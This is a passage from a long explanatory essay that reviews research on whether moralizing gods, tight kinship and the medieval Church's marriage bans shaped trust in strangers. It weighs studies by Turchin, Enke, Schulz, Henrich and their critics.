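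M(now) = a + b·M(a century ago) + c·N + h·L + g·X(a century ago) + chance,

where M is the religion score, N the scores of nearby societies, L the scores of societies with related languages, and X a possible cause such as warfare, crop yields or complexity. If X still helps to predict M after the model has accounted for the other terms, it may be a cause. The researchers ran the same kind of model with complexity as the outcome. They concluded that warfare and productive farming drove both complexity and moralizing religion, and that neither of these directly caused the other.

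Other researchers asked why warfare should have produced moralizing religion only in some places. Turchin and colleagues answer that mounted warfare spread outwards from the Eurasian steppe, so it put pressure on nearby regions first. They also suggest that mounted warfare and moralizing religion both contributed to further increases in social complexity. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that such religion did not drive complexity, and it comes close to the later version of the Big Gods hypothesis. The method is also limited, because warfare could precede religion by a century without causing it if a third factor affected warfare first and religion later. Purzycki and colleagues claim that their simulations show that the method cannot test causes, while Turchin and colleagues say that the simulations rest on deeply flawed assumptions.

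In 2015, Nicolas Baumard and colleagues proposed that growing wealth led to moralizing religions. They argued that people who live comfortably, and expect to continue doing so, become more interested in self-control and cooperation and less interested in taking what they can. Using estimates of the energy available to people in northern China, northern India and the eastern Mediterranean, they found that economic development explained the rise of these religions better than population or political complexity did. However, their evidence covered only three regions, and in 2014 Carlos Botero and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite pattern, with belief in moralizing high gods more common where resources were scarce or uncertain. Turchin and colleagues tested the wealth theory with crop yields, but they agree that evidence such as the size of houses would be a better measure of comfort,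 because a peasant on fertile land may hand most of the harvest to a landlord.

Léo Fitouchi, Manvir Singh and colleagues see religion as a tool of mutual policing, which needs neither wealth nor war. A herder gains if his neighbours believe that the ancestors strike cattle thieves dead, and he can easily tell them so. His neighbours have the same reason to tell him, so everyone repeats the warning. The belief can spread even if it makes nobody more honest, as long as people think it works on others. This could explain why small societies have punishing spirits. It is less clear why people would believe a warning that so obviously serves the person giving it. Norenzayan and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that people find a belief more convincing when those who profess it make sacrifices for it, such as fasting or enduring painful rituals.

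### Is there a link to explain?

All these theories assume that moralizing gods are more common in large societies. Aaron Lightner and colleagues have questioned whether that link exists. Bendixen and colleagues point out that the databases used as evidence for it don't cover a representative sample of cultures, have gaps that follow a pattern, and rely on some outdated coding. For example, some databases count a god as moralizing only if he also created the world.

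Whether moralizing gods came before or after large societies can depend on how "moralizing gods" are defined. Guy Swanson surveyed 50 societies and found moralizing high gods in only six, but he found some supernatural punishment or reward for helping or harming others in all 50. Christopher Boehm later reviewed 18 hunter-gatherer societies and found that people in every one believed supernatural forces punished at least one kind of antisocial behaviour. Turchin and colleagues reply that people in Boehm's sample believed more consistently in supernatural punishment for breaking taboos unrelated to morality than for wronging others.

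The original observers may also have missed moralizing gods in small societies. Beheim and colleagues point out that two major databases record the Abipón of Paraguay as having no high god, partly on the word of a missionary who called native Americans slow, dull and stupid. The Seshat data they examined recorded no moralizing gods among the Orokaiva of Papua New Guinea, although the cited source describes demigods who founded the institutions that embodied the people's moral rules. If observers overlooked such beliefs more often in small societies than in large ones, their prejudices explain part of the old correlation between moralizing gods and the size of societies.

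Beheim and colleagues still think that as societies grew, the range of people under a god's authority widened from a clan or region to all of humanity, and punishments came to include the afterlife. For cooperation with strangers, the number of people a god protects matters more than whether he punishes wrongdoing, because a spirit who punishes theft within the clan gives nobody a reason to be honest with a foreign trader. Yet none of the ten religious features that Turchin and colleagues coded covers whether a god punishes wrongs done to outsiders.

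## Do strong family ties make people less trusting of outsiders?

On average, people from societies with strong extended families trust outsiders less than other people do. The broadest evidence comes from the economist Benjamin Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, who also found that such societies tend to have a different kind of morality. It is harder to show that strong family ties cause the distrust, because most of the evidence compares societies that also differ in many other ways.

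Kinship intensity is how strongly marriage, residence, descent and mutual duty bind people into extended family groups. Where it is high, a man's relatives may decide which field he farms, whom he marries and whom he fights. This makes relatives reliable partners but does little to make strangers reliable.

### How a lineage enforces cooperation

A lineage is a group of people who trace their descent from a known ancestor through one line only, usually the father's. When descent runs through the father, a man's children belong to his lineage, while his sister's children belong to her husband's. Because each person belongs to exactly one lineage, the lineage can own land and act as a unit. Where people count relatives on both sides, even the children of two brothers have partly different families, so the group has no clear boundary.

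Enke notes that a lineage can have more than 1,000 members. Shared genes explain little of their loyalty to one another, since even second cousins have only a 1 in 32 chance of sharing a gene by descent. Lineages rely instead on property, marriage and revenge to keep members loyal.

Moscona, Nunn and Robinson (2020), in *Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa*, quote the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, who wrote that the kin group controls the use of land, and avenges the killing of a member or demands compensation for it. A man who cheats his cousin therefore risks losing the goodwill of the relatives who control his land, and whom he will deal with for the rest of his life.

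Bahrami-Rad (2019) argues that where daughters inherit land, their male relatives try to marry them off within the community so that the land isn't divided. In data on preindustrial societies and on people in Indonesia, female inheritance was associated with more cousin marriage, more arranged marriage and less participation by women in the economy. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of cousin marriage* (2018) quotes the economist Lena Edlund's related theory about Muslim societies. In this theory, fathers contribute their daughters to an extended family's pool of brides, and in return their sons may marry from it. The sons earn their place by guarding their sisters' "honor" and obeying the clan's elders, whose approval they need to find a wife.

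Revenge by relatives protects family members from outsiders. Suppose a robber gains 5 by robbing a man, but the victim's relatives have an even chance of catching the robber and taking 20. The robber then loses 5 on average. A traveller without relatives nearby has nobody to avenge him, so the robber keeps the full 5.

When someone is wronged, his lineage often takes revenge on the offender's relatives as well as the offender, which gives those relatives a reason to restrain their kinsman. Medieval towns were similarly held responsible for their merchants' debts. The threat of revenge can keep peace between lineages that know each other, but it gives nobody a reason to be honest with an outsider who has no lineage or who will never find out who cheated him.

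### What the members gain

Enke cites studies showing that hunter-gatherers live mostly with people who are not their relatives and form new groups easily, contrary to the common assumption that strong extended families are a relic of life in small bands. Farmers and herders need a dependable group of moderate size to bring in a harvest before it spoils, build irrigation works or defend their territory, and an extended family can provide one. Families may also have grown tighter where disease made travel dangerous. In Enke's data, the local climate's suitability for malaria and people's reliance on hunting and gathering together explain almost a quarter of the worldwide variation in how tight kinship is.

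A lineage can also raise an army quickly. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rega villagers formed the Raia Mutomboki ("angry citizens") to defend themselves against a Rwandan rebel group. Moscona and colleagues think the movement would probably not have emerged without the Rega's lineages.

Tight kinship seems to have become a disadvantage only recently. Economists often use population density to measure preindustrial prosperity, because richer land supported more people. Enke found that, from 1500 until about the Industrial Revolution, countries with tight kinship were not noticeably less densely populated than others. A gap then opened quickly, and today these countries are much poorer. If so, favouring relatives has become poorly suited to an economy that rewards dealing with strangers. But European societies tend to have looser kinship, and Europe industrialised first,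 so any other advantage Europe had at the time could produce the same pattern.

### Measuring tightness

Enke built his score from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database in which the anthropologist George Murdock summarised written descriptions of societies before industrialization. Later researchers extended it to about 1,300 ethnic groups. Enke asked four yes-or-no questions about each group:

- Do people live in extended families rather than independent nuclear ones?
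- Does custom expect a married couple to live with the husband's relatives or the wife's?
- Do people trace descent through one line only?
- Do they live in localized clans, such as neighbourhoods that each belong to one clan?

The score is the share of questions answered "yes", so it runs from 0 to 1. Speakers of Min Chinese traditionally lived in extended families, stayed with parents after marriage and traced descent through a lineage, so they score at least 0.75. The 14 ethnic groups within China's present borders average 0.8.

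To study people alive today, Enke estimated each country's score from the languages its people speak and the places their ancestors came from. He gave migrants the score of the country where they or their parents were born.

### Why family structure might shape morals

Enke uses a simple model to explain how different morals could develop. People are spread around a circle, and the distance *d* between two of them, from 0 to 1, shows how distantly they are related. They play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which distant partners bring larger gains, because they have more different skills to exchange. Each person also cares about his partner's earnings. He gives the earnings of family members a weight of γ, and those of anyone else a weight of

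γ × [1 − *d*(1 − θ)],

where θ measures how universal his moral values are. If θ is 0, he cares less about people the more distant they are. If θ is 1, he cares about everyone equally. The loose and tight societies start out differing only in how distant a relative can be and still count as family.

A person cooperates if the weight he gives his partner is at least c/b, which is also the threshold for reciprocity and reputation. Suppose c = 1, b = 3 and γ = 1/2. In a loose society, where nobody counts as family and θ is 0, people cooperate with partners up to a distance of 0.33. In a tight society, where family extends to 0.40, they cooperate up to 0.40, so the tight society starts with an advantage.

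Parents can raise θ by teaching their children to believe in a moralizing god. Raising θ to 0.2 moves the limit from 0.33 to 0.42 in the loose society, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 in the tight one, so loose-kinship parents have much more reason to start. Each further increase in θ extends the limit by more than the last, to 0.56 when θ is 0.4 and to 0.83 when θ is 0.6. Once people cooperate with everyone, parents stop teaching the religion because it can't extend cooperation any further. Tight-kinship parents start only when new technology makes distant partners more valuable, and by then their society is behind the loose one.

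The model shows that family structure alone could produce different morals, but not that it did, because it assumes that family structure came first. Enke accepts that morals may also have shaped families.

### Two kinds of moral system

People in societies with loose kinship put more weight on universal values such as fairness and individual rights. They report relatively more guilt, which a person can feel even when nobody knows what he did, and are relatively more willing to punish someone who treats others unfairly. People in societies with tight kinship put more weight on loyalty to their group and attach more moral importance to purity and disgust. They report relatively more shame, which depends on what others know, and lean more towards avenging wrongs done to themselves.

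The table shows the estimated difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1. The difference is in standard deviations, which measure how widely people or societies typically vary. In a bell-shaped distribution, a rise of one standard deviation moves someone from the middle to above about 84% of people, and a rise of 0.3 moves them to above about 62%.

| What Enke measured | Who | Difference with the tightest kinship |
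|---|---|---|
| Accepting violence against outsiders more than against insiders | 61 preindustrial groups | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Loyalty to the local community | 83 preindustrial groups | +1.1 to +1.2 |
| Belief in a moralizing god | About 770 preindustrial groups | −0.8 to −0.4 |
| Trust in insiders minus trust in outsiders | About 70 countries | +1.4 to +1.5 |
| The same gap in trust | About 21,800 people, compared with other ethnic groups in their own country | +0.35 to +0.4 |
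| Loyalty and respect minus fairness and rights | About 28,000 migrants | +0.3 to +0.4 |
| Revenge minus punishing on behalf of others | 74 countries | +0.8 to +1.2 |
| The same gap in punishment | About 2,300 migrants | +0.3 |
| Shame minus guilt | About 2,600 students in 36 countries | +0.2 to +0.3 |

Survey respondents said how much they trusted their family, their neighbours, people they knew, people they had just met, people of another religion and foreigners. People from tight-kinship societies trusted their family and neighbours more than people from other societies did, and trusted the other groups less. The difference widened with social distance.

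Migrants provide a useful test because they live under the same laws as their neighbours but grew up with different family traditions. Differences between migrants are much smaller than differences between countries, partly because individuals vary far more than national averages do. These differences are also between migrants from the two extremes of the score. When two migrants' countries of origin differ by only one of the four family traits, the predicted difference in their moral values is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

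The evidence on shame and guilt is the weakest. Enke used students' reports of how long and how intensely they felt each emotion. Once he adjusted for countries' past dependence on hunting and for the age of the ethnographic records, chance could explain the link with tight kinship. He also found that people in tight-kinship countries search Google for "shame" relatively more often than for "guilt", but people may search for these words out of curiosity or for homework.

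The evidence on religion fits the model's unusual prediction. Before industrialization, groups with loose kinship were more likely to have a moralizing god, but today people from such backgrounds are less likely to believe in hell. Enke treats the modern result as tentative, because a few religions have spread so widely that there are few independent cases. The historical result depends on the kind of database coding that critics of research on moralizing gods distrust.

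### How far to trust the score

The average description in the *Ethnographic Atlas* dates from about 1900. A family in Lagos or Shanghai today may live in a household nothing like the one an ethnographer described. Outdated descriptions usually hide real differences, but they can also create false ones if the observers expected clan members to distrust outsiders. Enke considers this unlikely, because the theories linking family structure to morals are mostly recent.

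Galton's problem applies here too, because the scores of neighbouring groups are correlated at 0.66. To estimate the uncertainty in his results, Enke sorted about 1,250 ethnic groups into only 117 clusters by language. Some of his most striking historical results rest on a few dozen groups.

He therefore also compared nearby groups within the same country, no more than 500 kilometres apart. Groups with tighter kinship were still less likely to have a moralizing god and more likely to have government at the village level. But the original difference in how much government they had above the village was no longer reliable. The main results also held when he left out Africa, where kinship is especially tight.

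### Lineages, trust and war in Africa

In an earlier working paper on trust within Africa, Moscona, Nunn and Robinson found that people from ethnic groups organised into lineages that divide into smaller branches trusted non-relatives less than people from other groups did, but trusted relatives no more. The pattern appeared mainly in rural areas, where lineages still organise daily life. This supports the idea that the lineages themselves affect trust, although the countryside differs from towns in other ways too.

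Their 2020 study was about violence. When two men in such a society quarrel, each can call on everyone more closely related to him than to his opponent. A quarrel between brothers therefore stays small, but one between distant cousins can draw in hundreds of people on each side. Moscona and colleagues used published ethnographies to classify 145 African ethnic groups, 74 with such lineages and 71 without. They counted the deadly conflicts recorded in each group's territory between 1997 and 2014.

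The territories of lineage societies had about twice as many deadly incidents as those of other societies. The regressions use logarithms, and the estimates taken literally imply closer to three times as many, so "twice" looks like a low estimate. The two kinds of society were similar in nearly all the other traits the researchers checked, including climate, farming and reliance on herding. Lineage societies did have less central government in the past, but adjusting for this changed the results little.

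In a stricter test, Moscona and colleagues compared 68 pairs of neighbouring groups, one with lineages and one without, by dividing the land near their shared border into 10-by-10-kilometre squares. Rainfall and soil change gradually across such a border, while family structure changes abruptly. Violence was again higher on the lineage side. There was no such jump in violence at borders between groups that differed in other ways but not in their lineages.

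The type of violence also fits the explanation. Lineages were linked most strongly to retaliation and to conflicts that were long or killed many people, and only weakly to the outbreak of new conflicts. This suggests that lineages mainly make quarrels larger and longer. Much of the violence was between rebels and governments, so the study provides little evidence about how people treat a passing trader. Another limit is that the study assigned conflicts to ethnic groups by location, because the records named the groups involved in only about 9% of cases.

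### When American states banned cousin marriage

Bans on cousin marriage provide a different kind of evidence, because families don't choose the change themselves. Ghosh, Hwang and Squires (2023), in *Economic Consequences of Kinship*, studied American states that passed such bans. Marriage records rarely say whether a couple are cousins, so the researchers counted couples who had the same surname before they married, as the children of two brothers usually do. If 1% of brides and 1% of grooms are called Hale, chance alone should produce one Hale-Hale marriage in 10,000. If there are ten, the other nine are probably between relatives.

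The researchers applied this method to millions of records from the eighteenth to the twentieth century, then examined how the bans affected successive generations. *Marrying your cousin*, an article in the student newspaper The Ubyssey, reports that they followed people through the censuses of 1850 to 1940.

Ghosh and colleagues found that after the bans, people from families with high rates of cousin marriage moved from farms to towns and gradually took better-paid jobs. These families also spread out over more places and occupations. More people ended up in institutions for the elderly, sick or destitute, which suggests that relatives were caring for them less. Posch and Raz found a similar loss of family support as American counties gained access to markets.

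Better health could be another explanation, because children of cousins have a higher risk of dying young. Hwang, Jakob and Squires (2025), in *Health Effects of Cousin Marriage*, compared how long these children lived with how long the children of their parents' brothers and sisters lived. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless attribute the moves and better jobs to looser family ties, not genetics.

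This is good evidence that marriage rules affect how far people depend on their relatives, but the census did not measure trust in strangers. A farmer's son who takes a job in town has to deal with strangers every day, and he may learn to trust them or just put up with them. The United States already had courts, banks and wage work for people leaving their families' farms, so a ban might do more harm in places where relatives are the only insurance.

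Distrust can also strengthen families. The Institute for Family Studies' *Why Every State Should Ban First Cousin Marriage* describes a cycle in which fathers who cannot trust their neighbours find spouses for their children among relatives, and relying on relatives then makes everyone else seem less trustworthy. If that is right, strong families and distrust will occur together, whichever came first. Something outside the family has to change to break the cycle. Researchers have looked for such a change in the medieval Church's marriage rules.

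### Is it freedom to choose partners?

Strong family ties also limit whom people can deal with. Baumard, André and Sperber argue that fairness comes from the freedom to choose partners. If they are right, people in loose-kinship societies may be kinder to strangers because they compete for friends, colleagues and spouses, and their moral upbringing may matter less.

Claessens and Kyritsis (2022), in *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries*, tested whether people are more prosocial in countries with higher relational mobility, which is how freely people can choose and leave their relationships. They registered their prediction that this would be so in advance. They combined relational mobility scores from an earlier online survey in 39 countries with a survey of 27,125 people in 27 countries. The second survey asked how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros people would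 give to a good cause, how willing they were to return favours, and whether they assumed that others had only the best intentions.

Contrary to the hypothesis, relational mobility was almost unrelated to the three measures taken together, even after adjusting for harsh environments, traditional ways of farming, and similarities between countries that are close together or speak related languages. People in societies with more relational mobility were perhaps slightly more generous, but they were less likely to assume good intentions. A second study, of 54,728 people in 32 countries, found no positive link between relational mobility and general trust, collective action or disapproval of cheating.

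Only trust in people of another religion rose with mobility, and Enke's measure included them among the outsiders. Freedom to choose partners might therefore explain part of the gap in trust between insiders and outsiders, even though it doesn't explain prosocial behaviour in general. The first study covered only 27 countries, so it could also have missed a small effect. It did not adjust for family structure, so it cannot show whether mobility and kinship would each predict trust if researchers measured both in the same people.

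## Did the medieval Church's marriage rules make Europeans more cooperative with strangers?

They may have, but the best evidence suggests a small effect on how much Europeans trust strangers today, and nobody has measured medieval Europeans' trust in strangers. The Church's ban on cousin marriage could have broken a cycle in which strong families and distrust of outsiders sustain each other.

The anthropologist Jack Goody linked Europe's unusual families to Christian marriage rules in his 1983 book *The Development of the Family and Marriage in Europe*. In 2019, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, turned the idea into a theory about psychology and tested it with data. Joseph Henrich, one of the team, expanded it the next year in his book *The WEIRDest People in the World*. The theory has four steps:

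1. The Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church, banned the marriages that held clans together.
2. Clans and extended families broke up, and by 1500 most western Europeans lived in small households.
3. People who could no longer rely on a clan joined groups by choice, such as monasteries, chartered towns, guilds and universities, and later traded in impersonal markets.
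4. Children who grew up in this world became more individualistic, less obedient, and fairer and more trusting towards strangers.

### What the Church prohibited

*WEIRD People and The Western Church*, Passmore and Watts's critique of Henrich's book, lists some of the decrees he relies on. In 305, a synod at Elvira banned a widower from marrying his dead wife's sister. Around 600, Pope Gregory I wrote a letter prohibiting marriage between first cousins. In 874, a council at Douci banned marriage between third cousins and barred the children of incestuous marriages from succession. Early in the second millennium, the ban was extended to sixth cousins and to in-laws of the same degree.

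The ban covered about 5,500 cousins per person, from first to sixth, if every couple had two children who survived and married and no lines of descent overlapped. Of these, 4 were first cousins, 16 were second cousins and 4,096 were sixth cousins. A villager who obeyed the rule could marry hardly anyone nearby. Sixth cousins have only a 1 in 8,192 chance of sharing any given gene by descent, so avoiding inbreeding can't explain a ban that wide. Few people could have named their sixth cousins, so the rule must have been hard to enforce fully.

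Schulz and colleagues call these policies the Church's marriage and family programme. Its marriage bans also covered step-relatives and spiritual relatives such as godparents. The Church promoted marriage by choice and often required newlyweds to set up their own household. It opposed polygamy, concubinage, remarriage and legal adoption, which had helped families produce heirs, and many lineages died out without an heir.

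Other religions treated the family differently. Zoroastrians in Persia glorified marriage between close relatives. Islam limited a man to four wives, but its inheritance customs encouraged women to marry their father's brother's son. The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, adopted some of the Western prohibitions late, enforced them without enthusiasm, and never accepted the broad ban on cousin marriage. Coptic and Nestorian Christians went on marrying their cousins for at least another thousand years. Researchers can therefore compare Christians who lived under the Western rules with Christians who mostly did not.

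### Measuring families and the Church

The kinship intensity index combines five traits that ethnographers recorded in the *Ethnographic Atlas*, the database of preindustrial societies that Benjamin Enke also used for his score of tight and loose kinship:

- **Cousin marriage:** whether custom favours it.
- **Polygyny:** whether men may have several wives.
- **Shared households:** whether several generations of married relatives live together.
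- **Lineages:** whether people trace descent mainly through one parent's side.
- **Community organisation:** whether clans live in their own neighbourhoods and people marry inside the community.

Schulz and colleagues put the five traits on a common scale and averaged them into an index. They added the first two traits and marriage inside the community to Enke's list. They used language family trees to extend the index from 1,291 societies to more than 7,000, then averaged it for each country, weighting each people by its size. Because the ethnographers' descriptions are old, the researchers also collected twentieth-century rates of actual cousin marriage.

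The researchers counted how many centuries the ancestors of each country's people had spent under the Western or the Eastern Church before 1500, adjusting for later migration. The United States' total therefore includes the centuries that European Americans' ancestors spent under the Church in Europe. Within Europe, the researchers divided the map into small cells and recorded, for every half-century from 550 to 1500, whether each cell had a bishop's seat within 100 kilometres, a journey of two or three days. A region that came entirely within that distance in the year 1000 has about five centuries of exposure, while a region where only half the area did has about two and a half.

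They then assembled 24 psychological outcomes, with five on individualism, six on conformity and 13 on impersonal prosociality. In one of the individualism tasks, people choose whether a rabbit belongs with a dog, which is another animal, or with a carrot, which it eats. Several of the prosociality outcomes measure what people did instead of what they said. These include voluntary blood donations, the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York, whose immunity let them ignore the fines, and a game in which students reported their own die rolls for money. Another outcome is a survey measure of trust in outsiders minus trust in insiders, much like Enke's.

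### Results at three levels

The broadest comparison by Schulz and colleagues is between countries and adjusts for latitude, ruggedness, distance to waterways and suitability for farming. The second covers 440 regions in 36 European countries and compares each region only with others in the same country, which removes national differences in wealth, law and government. The third covers adults born in Europe to immigrant mothers. Like Enke's comparison of migrants, it compares people who live under the same institutions but have different family backgrounds.

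The table shows how much more prosocial people are, on average, with 500 more years of exposure to each Church. The brackets show the range within two standard errors of each estimate. The units are standard deviations, except for blood donations.

| Comparison | Outcome | 500 more years of the Western Church | 500 more years of the Eastern Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 countries | Trust in outsiders minus trust in insiders | +0.9 (0.5 to 1.3) | +0.05 (−0.55 to 0.65) |
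| 135 countries | Blood donations per 1,000 people | +14 (9 to 18) | +6 (−8 to 21) |
| European regions, about 229,000 people | General trust | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) | not estimated |
| European regions, about 227,000 people | Belief that most people are fair | +0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | not estimated |
| Children of immigrants, about 14,600 people | General trust | +0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | +0.13 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
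| Children of immigrants, about 14,600 people | Belief that most people are fair | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.14) | +0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) |

The difference between countries is large. But countries with many centuries under the Western Church are also mostly rich and well governed, and a country needs a working health service to collect blood from volunteers. Schulz and colleagues admit that such comparisons could have many other explanations, so they then studied regions and immigrants.

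Within Europe, the effect shrinks until it is too small to notice in daily life. A rise of 0.06 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the distribution to above about 52% of people. Part of the drop, as in Enke's data, comes from comparing individuals instead of national averages. The researchers call the regional effects large because all of Europe was Christian by 1500 and regional differences have had five centuries to even out. It is impressive that any trace remains after that long, but the trace is not important for explaining why one European trusts strangers and another does not.

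These small estimates are fairly stable, though. Schulz and colleagues ran 40 regressions across the four survey outcomes with different controls, and all the estimates were in the predicted direction, 34 of them clearly. The pattern also held among the 191 regions in formerly socialist countries. Adjusting for people's own faith and religiosity did not change the estimates for trust or fairness, which suggests that present-day belief does not explain them.

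### From cousin marriage to trust

Those results link the Church to trust but leave out the family, the middle step in the argument. Schulz and colleagues tested that step with records of cousin marriage. Across the regions of Italy, Spain, France and Turkey, people trusted strangers less and thought others less fair where more cousins had married. When the researchers compared only regions within the same country, all 27 regressions for trust, fairness and conformity gave results in the predicted direction, 19 of them clearly.

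The most striking evidence comes from 92 Italian provinces, where cousin marriage accounted for about a third of the variation in blood donations. Where the rate of cousin marriage was twice as high, people gave about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 inhabitants, against an average of 28. The researchers adjusted for schooling and for the old borders of the kingdoms of Naples and Sicily, so the familiar contrast between north and south doesn't fully explain the result.

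In the Italian provinces with the most cousin marriage, fewer than 30% of households used cheques, and families kept about 40% of their financial wealth in cash. Where cousin marriage was almost absent, more than 60% used cheques and families kept less than 15% in cash. These are real decisions about whether to rely on strangers, and the differences remain after adjusting for each household's education, income and wealth. But a family may avoid cheques because the local bank is bad, and whatever made the bank bad may also have made people distrustful.

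To test the effect of kinship separately from the Church, the researchers studied children of immigrants whose mothers came from countries with less than 120 years of the programme. Those from countries with more intensive kinship still trusted strangers less. The researchers also compared people whose families came from the same country but different ethnic groups. This comparison gave weaker evidence on trust and fairness. Both estimates were in the expected direction, but chance alone would produce differences at least that large between 5 and 10 times in 100.

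Schulz and colleagues estimated that kinship explains a substantial part of the link between the Church and psychology in the immigrant data. Their estimates from the other two datasets were too imprecise to be useful. They did not measure the third step of the theory, that guilds, monasteries and chartered towns taught Europeans to cooperate with strangers. They did not include data on how many people joined these associations, so this claim rests on historical argument. It is plausible enough, since medieval towns answered for their merchants' debts abroad much as a clan would have, although their citizens were mostly not relatives.

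### Were the bans enforced?

Marriage rules change families only if someone enforces them, and Schulz and colleagues point to the Frankish kings, who helped the Church impose its rules. Their Carolingian Empire covered much of western Europe when Charlemagne died in 814. The results held when the researchers replaced their count of centuries with a yes-or-no measure of whether a region had belonged to that empire.

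Ireland had been Christian for centuries before the Church's marriage rules took effect there. In *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* (2022), Henrich, replying to critics of his book, says that the Irish remained polygynous until after the Norman conquest, when the Church's programme was imposed on them. Living within two or three days' travel of a bishop is therefore only a rough sign that couples were obeying the rules.

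Records of cousin marriage show the same thing. The researchers counted requests in Italy, Spain and France for papal dispensations, which exempted cousins from the Church's ban on marrying each other. The Church was still granting these in the twentieth century, and people in some provinces used them often. Church leaders also kept issuing decrees on marriage for well over a thousand years. The repeated bans could mean that the Church was determined, or that people took little notice.

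The country-level measure has the opposite problem. Passmore and Watts object that it counts only the years in which a Christian ruler had put the marriage policies into effect. A ruler whose subjects already lived in small families would have found the policies easy to adopt, while one who depended on powerful clans might have refused them. Part of the correlation between Church exposure and loose kinship could then arise because societies with looser kinship were more likely to accept the rules.

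Comparing the Eastern and Western Churches partly tests this explanation, because the Eastern Church never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage. If that ban is what matters, centuries under the Eastern Church should have had much less effect. The comparison between countries mostly supports this for psychology, as the table shows. But when Passmore and Watts reproduced the original analysis of kinship, a century under the Eastern Church lowered the index by 0.19 standard deviations, almost as much as the 0.23 for a century under the Western Church.

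Among the children of immigrants, the estimated effects of the Eastern Church were larger than those of the Western Church for three of the four outcomes (trust, individualism and conformity). Schulz and colleagues had expected the Eastern effects to be similar but much weaker. Few countries were under the Eastern Church, so its estimates are imprecise and the difference may be due to chance. Still, these data, which best control for national institutions, do not show the clear contrast between the two Churches that the theory depends on.

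### Were European families already small?

The theory also requires that Europeans had strong clans before the Church intervened. If they didn't, Church leaders may have written down a change that was already under way. Passmore and Watts think the Church, the family, language and other parts of culture probably influenced one another. They note that hardly anyone recorded how ordinary people married in the early Christian centuries, and that Roman texts come mostly from rich and powerful men.

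Tombstones of Roman couples allow a surname test like the one Ghosh and colleagues applied to American marriages. In 1984, Shaw and Saller found few couples who shared a family name and concluded that close cousins rarely married in the western empire. Passmore and Watts cite this finding for the Roman aristocracy. Henrich reached the opposite conclusion from the same raw figures. Some conquered peoples took the names of emperors and generals, so couples could share a name by accident. To correct for this, he removed 90% of the matches where many people had the same name and 10% elsewhere. He then multiplied the remaining matches by four, because only one of the four kinds of first cousin has the same family name.

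If 8 couples in 100 share a name, removing 10% leaves 7.2, and multiplying by four gives 28.8%, Henrich's estimate for northern Italy. His other estimates are 19% for southern France, 25% for Spain and 72% for Noricum, roughly modern Austria. Most of these rates are higher than any in twentieth-century Italy, Spain or France.

Henrich regards the assumptions as conservative, since people in most societies prefer the kinds of cousin who would not share a name. But the estimates depend heavily on the assumed share of matching couples who were unrelated. The estimate for northern Italy would fall to 16% if half of its 8 matching couples were unrelated, and to about 3% if 90% were. The method also estimates that nearly three-quarters of couples in Noricum were cousins, which should make us suspicious of it. Henrich says his team is trying to obtain the actual frequencies of names, so that this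 share can be calculated instead of guessed.

The dispute over monogamy is similar. Passmore and Watts cite a study that used a family tree of Indo-European languages to infer that monogamy was common in Europe long before Christianity. Henrich answers that this method assumes people inherit customs from their ancestors, but people often copy them from neighbours or conquerors. When Fortier-Dubois, a student at Harvard, applied the same method to religion, it wrongly implied that there were Christians thousands of years before Jesus. The method also wrongly implied that the ancient Greeks and Romans had no slaves.

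That is a very effective reply to the language study, but the problem remains. Scheidel, another historian whom both sides cite, describes monogamous marriage as something that set the ancient Greeks apart, so part of the programme existed in the Mediterranean before the Church did.

Henrich also cites newer ancient DNA research. In some early European farming communities, men stayed where they were born and traced descent through their fathers, while their wives came from elsewhere, and there are signs that some men had several wives. Vikings in Scandinavia also practised polygyny. This is good evidence that many pre-Christian Europeans did not live in small monogamous households. It is weaker evidence of cousin marriage, because women who marry in from outside create ties between distant groups, which the kinship intensity index counts as looser kinship.

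The evidence therefore suggests that much of the north had clans, while some people in the south lived in smaller, monogamous families. The Church could have changed the clans a great deal while mostly confirming what the smaller families already did.

### Ten countries or one?

Galton's problem is severe here. France, Spain, Portugal and Italy have Latin-based languages and share a Church and much of their history, so they may count as a single case.

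Passmore and Watts reanalysed 148 countries using a family tree of the world's languages, so that countries with related languages counted as partly the same case. When they reproduced the original result, each century under the Western Church was associated with a kinship index 0.23 standard deviations lower. Adding the language tree reduced the figure to 0.06, with a plausible range of 0.01 to 0.10. They conclude that shared ancestry explains most, but not all, of the relationship.

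Henrich replies that controlling for language removes part of the Church's effect, because language and marriage rules spread together. Roman missionaries brought the Church to Kent, and English rulers later conquered Wales, Scotland and Ireland, where English then replaced much of the local speech. He adds that the 2019 study had already made other adjustments, such as comparing only countries on the same continent and allowing for distance and cultural similarity when estimating uncertainty.

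Both sides are partly right. If the Church spread with conquering peoples, the figure of 0.06 is too low. But then Wales, Scotland and Ireland are not independent evidence that the Church loosens kinship, and 0.23 is too high or at least much less certain than it looks. Henrich rightly complains that his critics attacked the weakest evidence and ignored the regional comparisons in the next chapter of his book. These are less open to the objection because they compare French regions with each other, but they also show the smallest effects on trust.

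### Other reasons for loose kinship

Trade could have weakened European family ties without the Church's marriage rules, because people who can earn wages and move for work depend less on relatives. Passmore and Watts cite recent research, including a study of women's social networks in rural Poland, in which people relied less on relatives as markets grew. Posch and Raz found a similar pattern as railways reached American counties. Henrich responds that European kinship broke down before impersonal markets appeared.

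The dates support him only in part. The Church issued more decrees on marriage in the seventh and eighth centuries, long before the Champagne fairs brought together merchants from Flanders and Italy. But the ban on marrying sixth cousins came early in the second millennium, when trade was also reviving. Markets and marriage rules may have been weakening family ties at the same time for some centuries, and no one has separated their effects.

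Farming is another possible explanation, since farmers gain from living in large family groups. Regions that took up farming earlier, or needed irrigation, might have tighter kinship for reasons unrelated to religion. Schulz and colleagues adjusted for how long ago farming began, irrigation potential, disease, and how well the land suits oats and rye. They report that their results generally held, although irrigation is the only adjustment whose effect they discuss separately.

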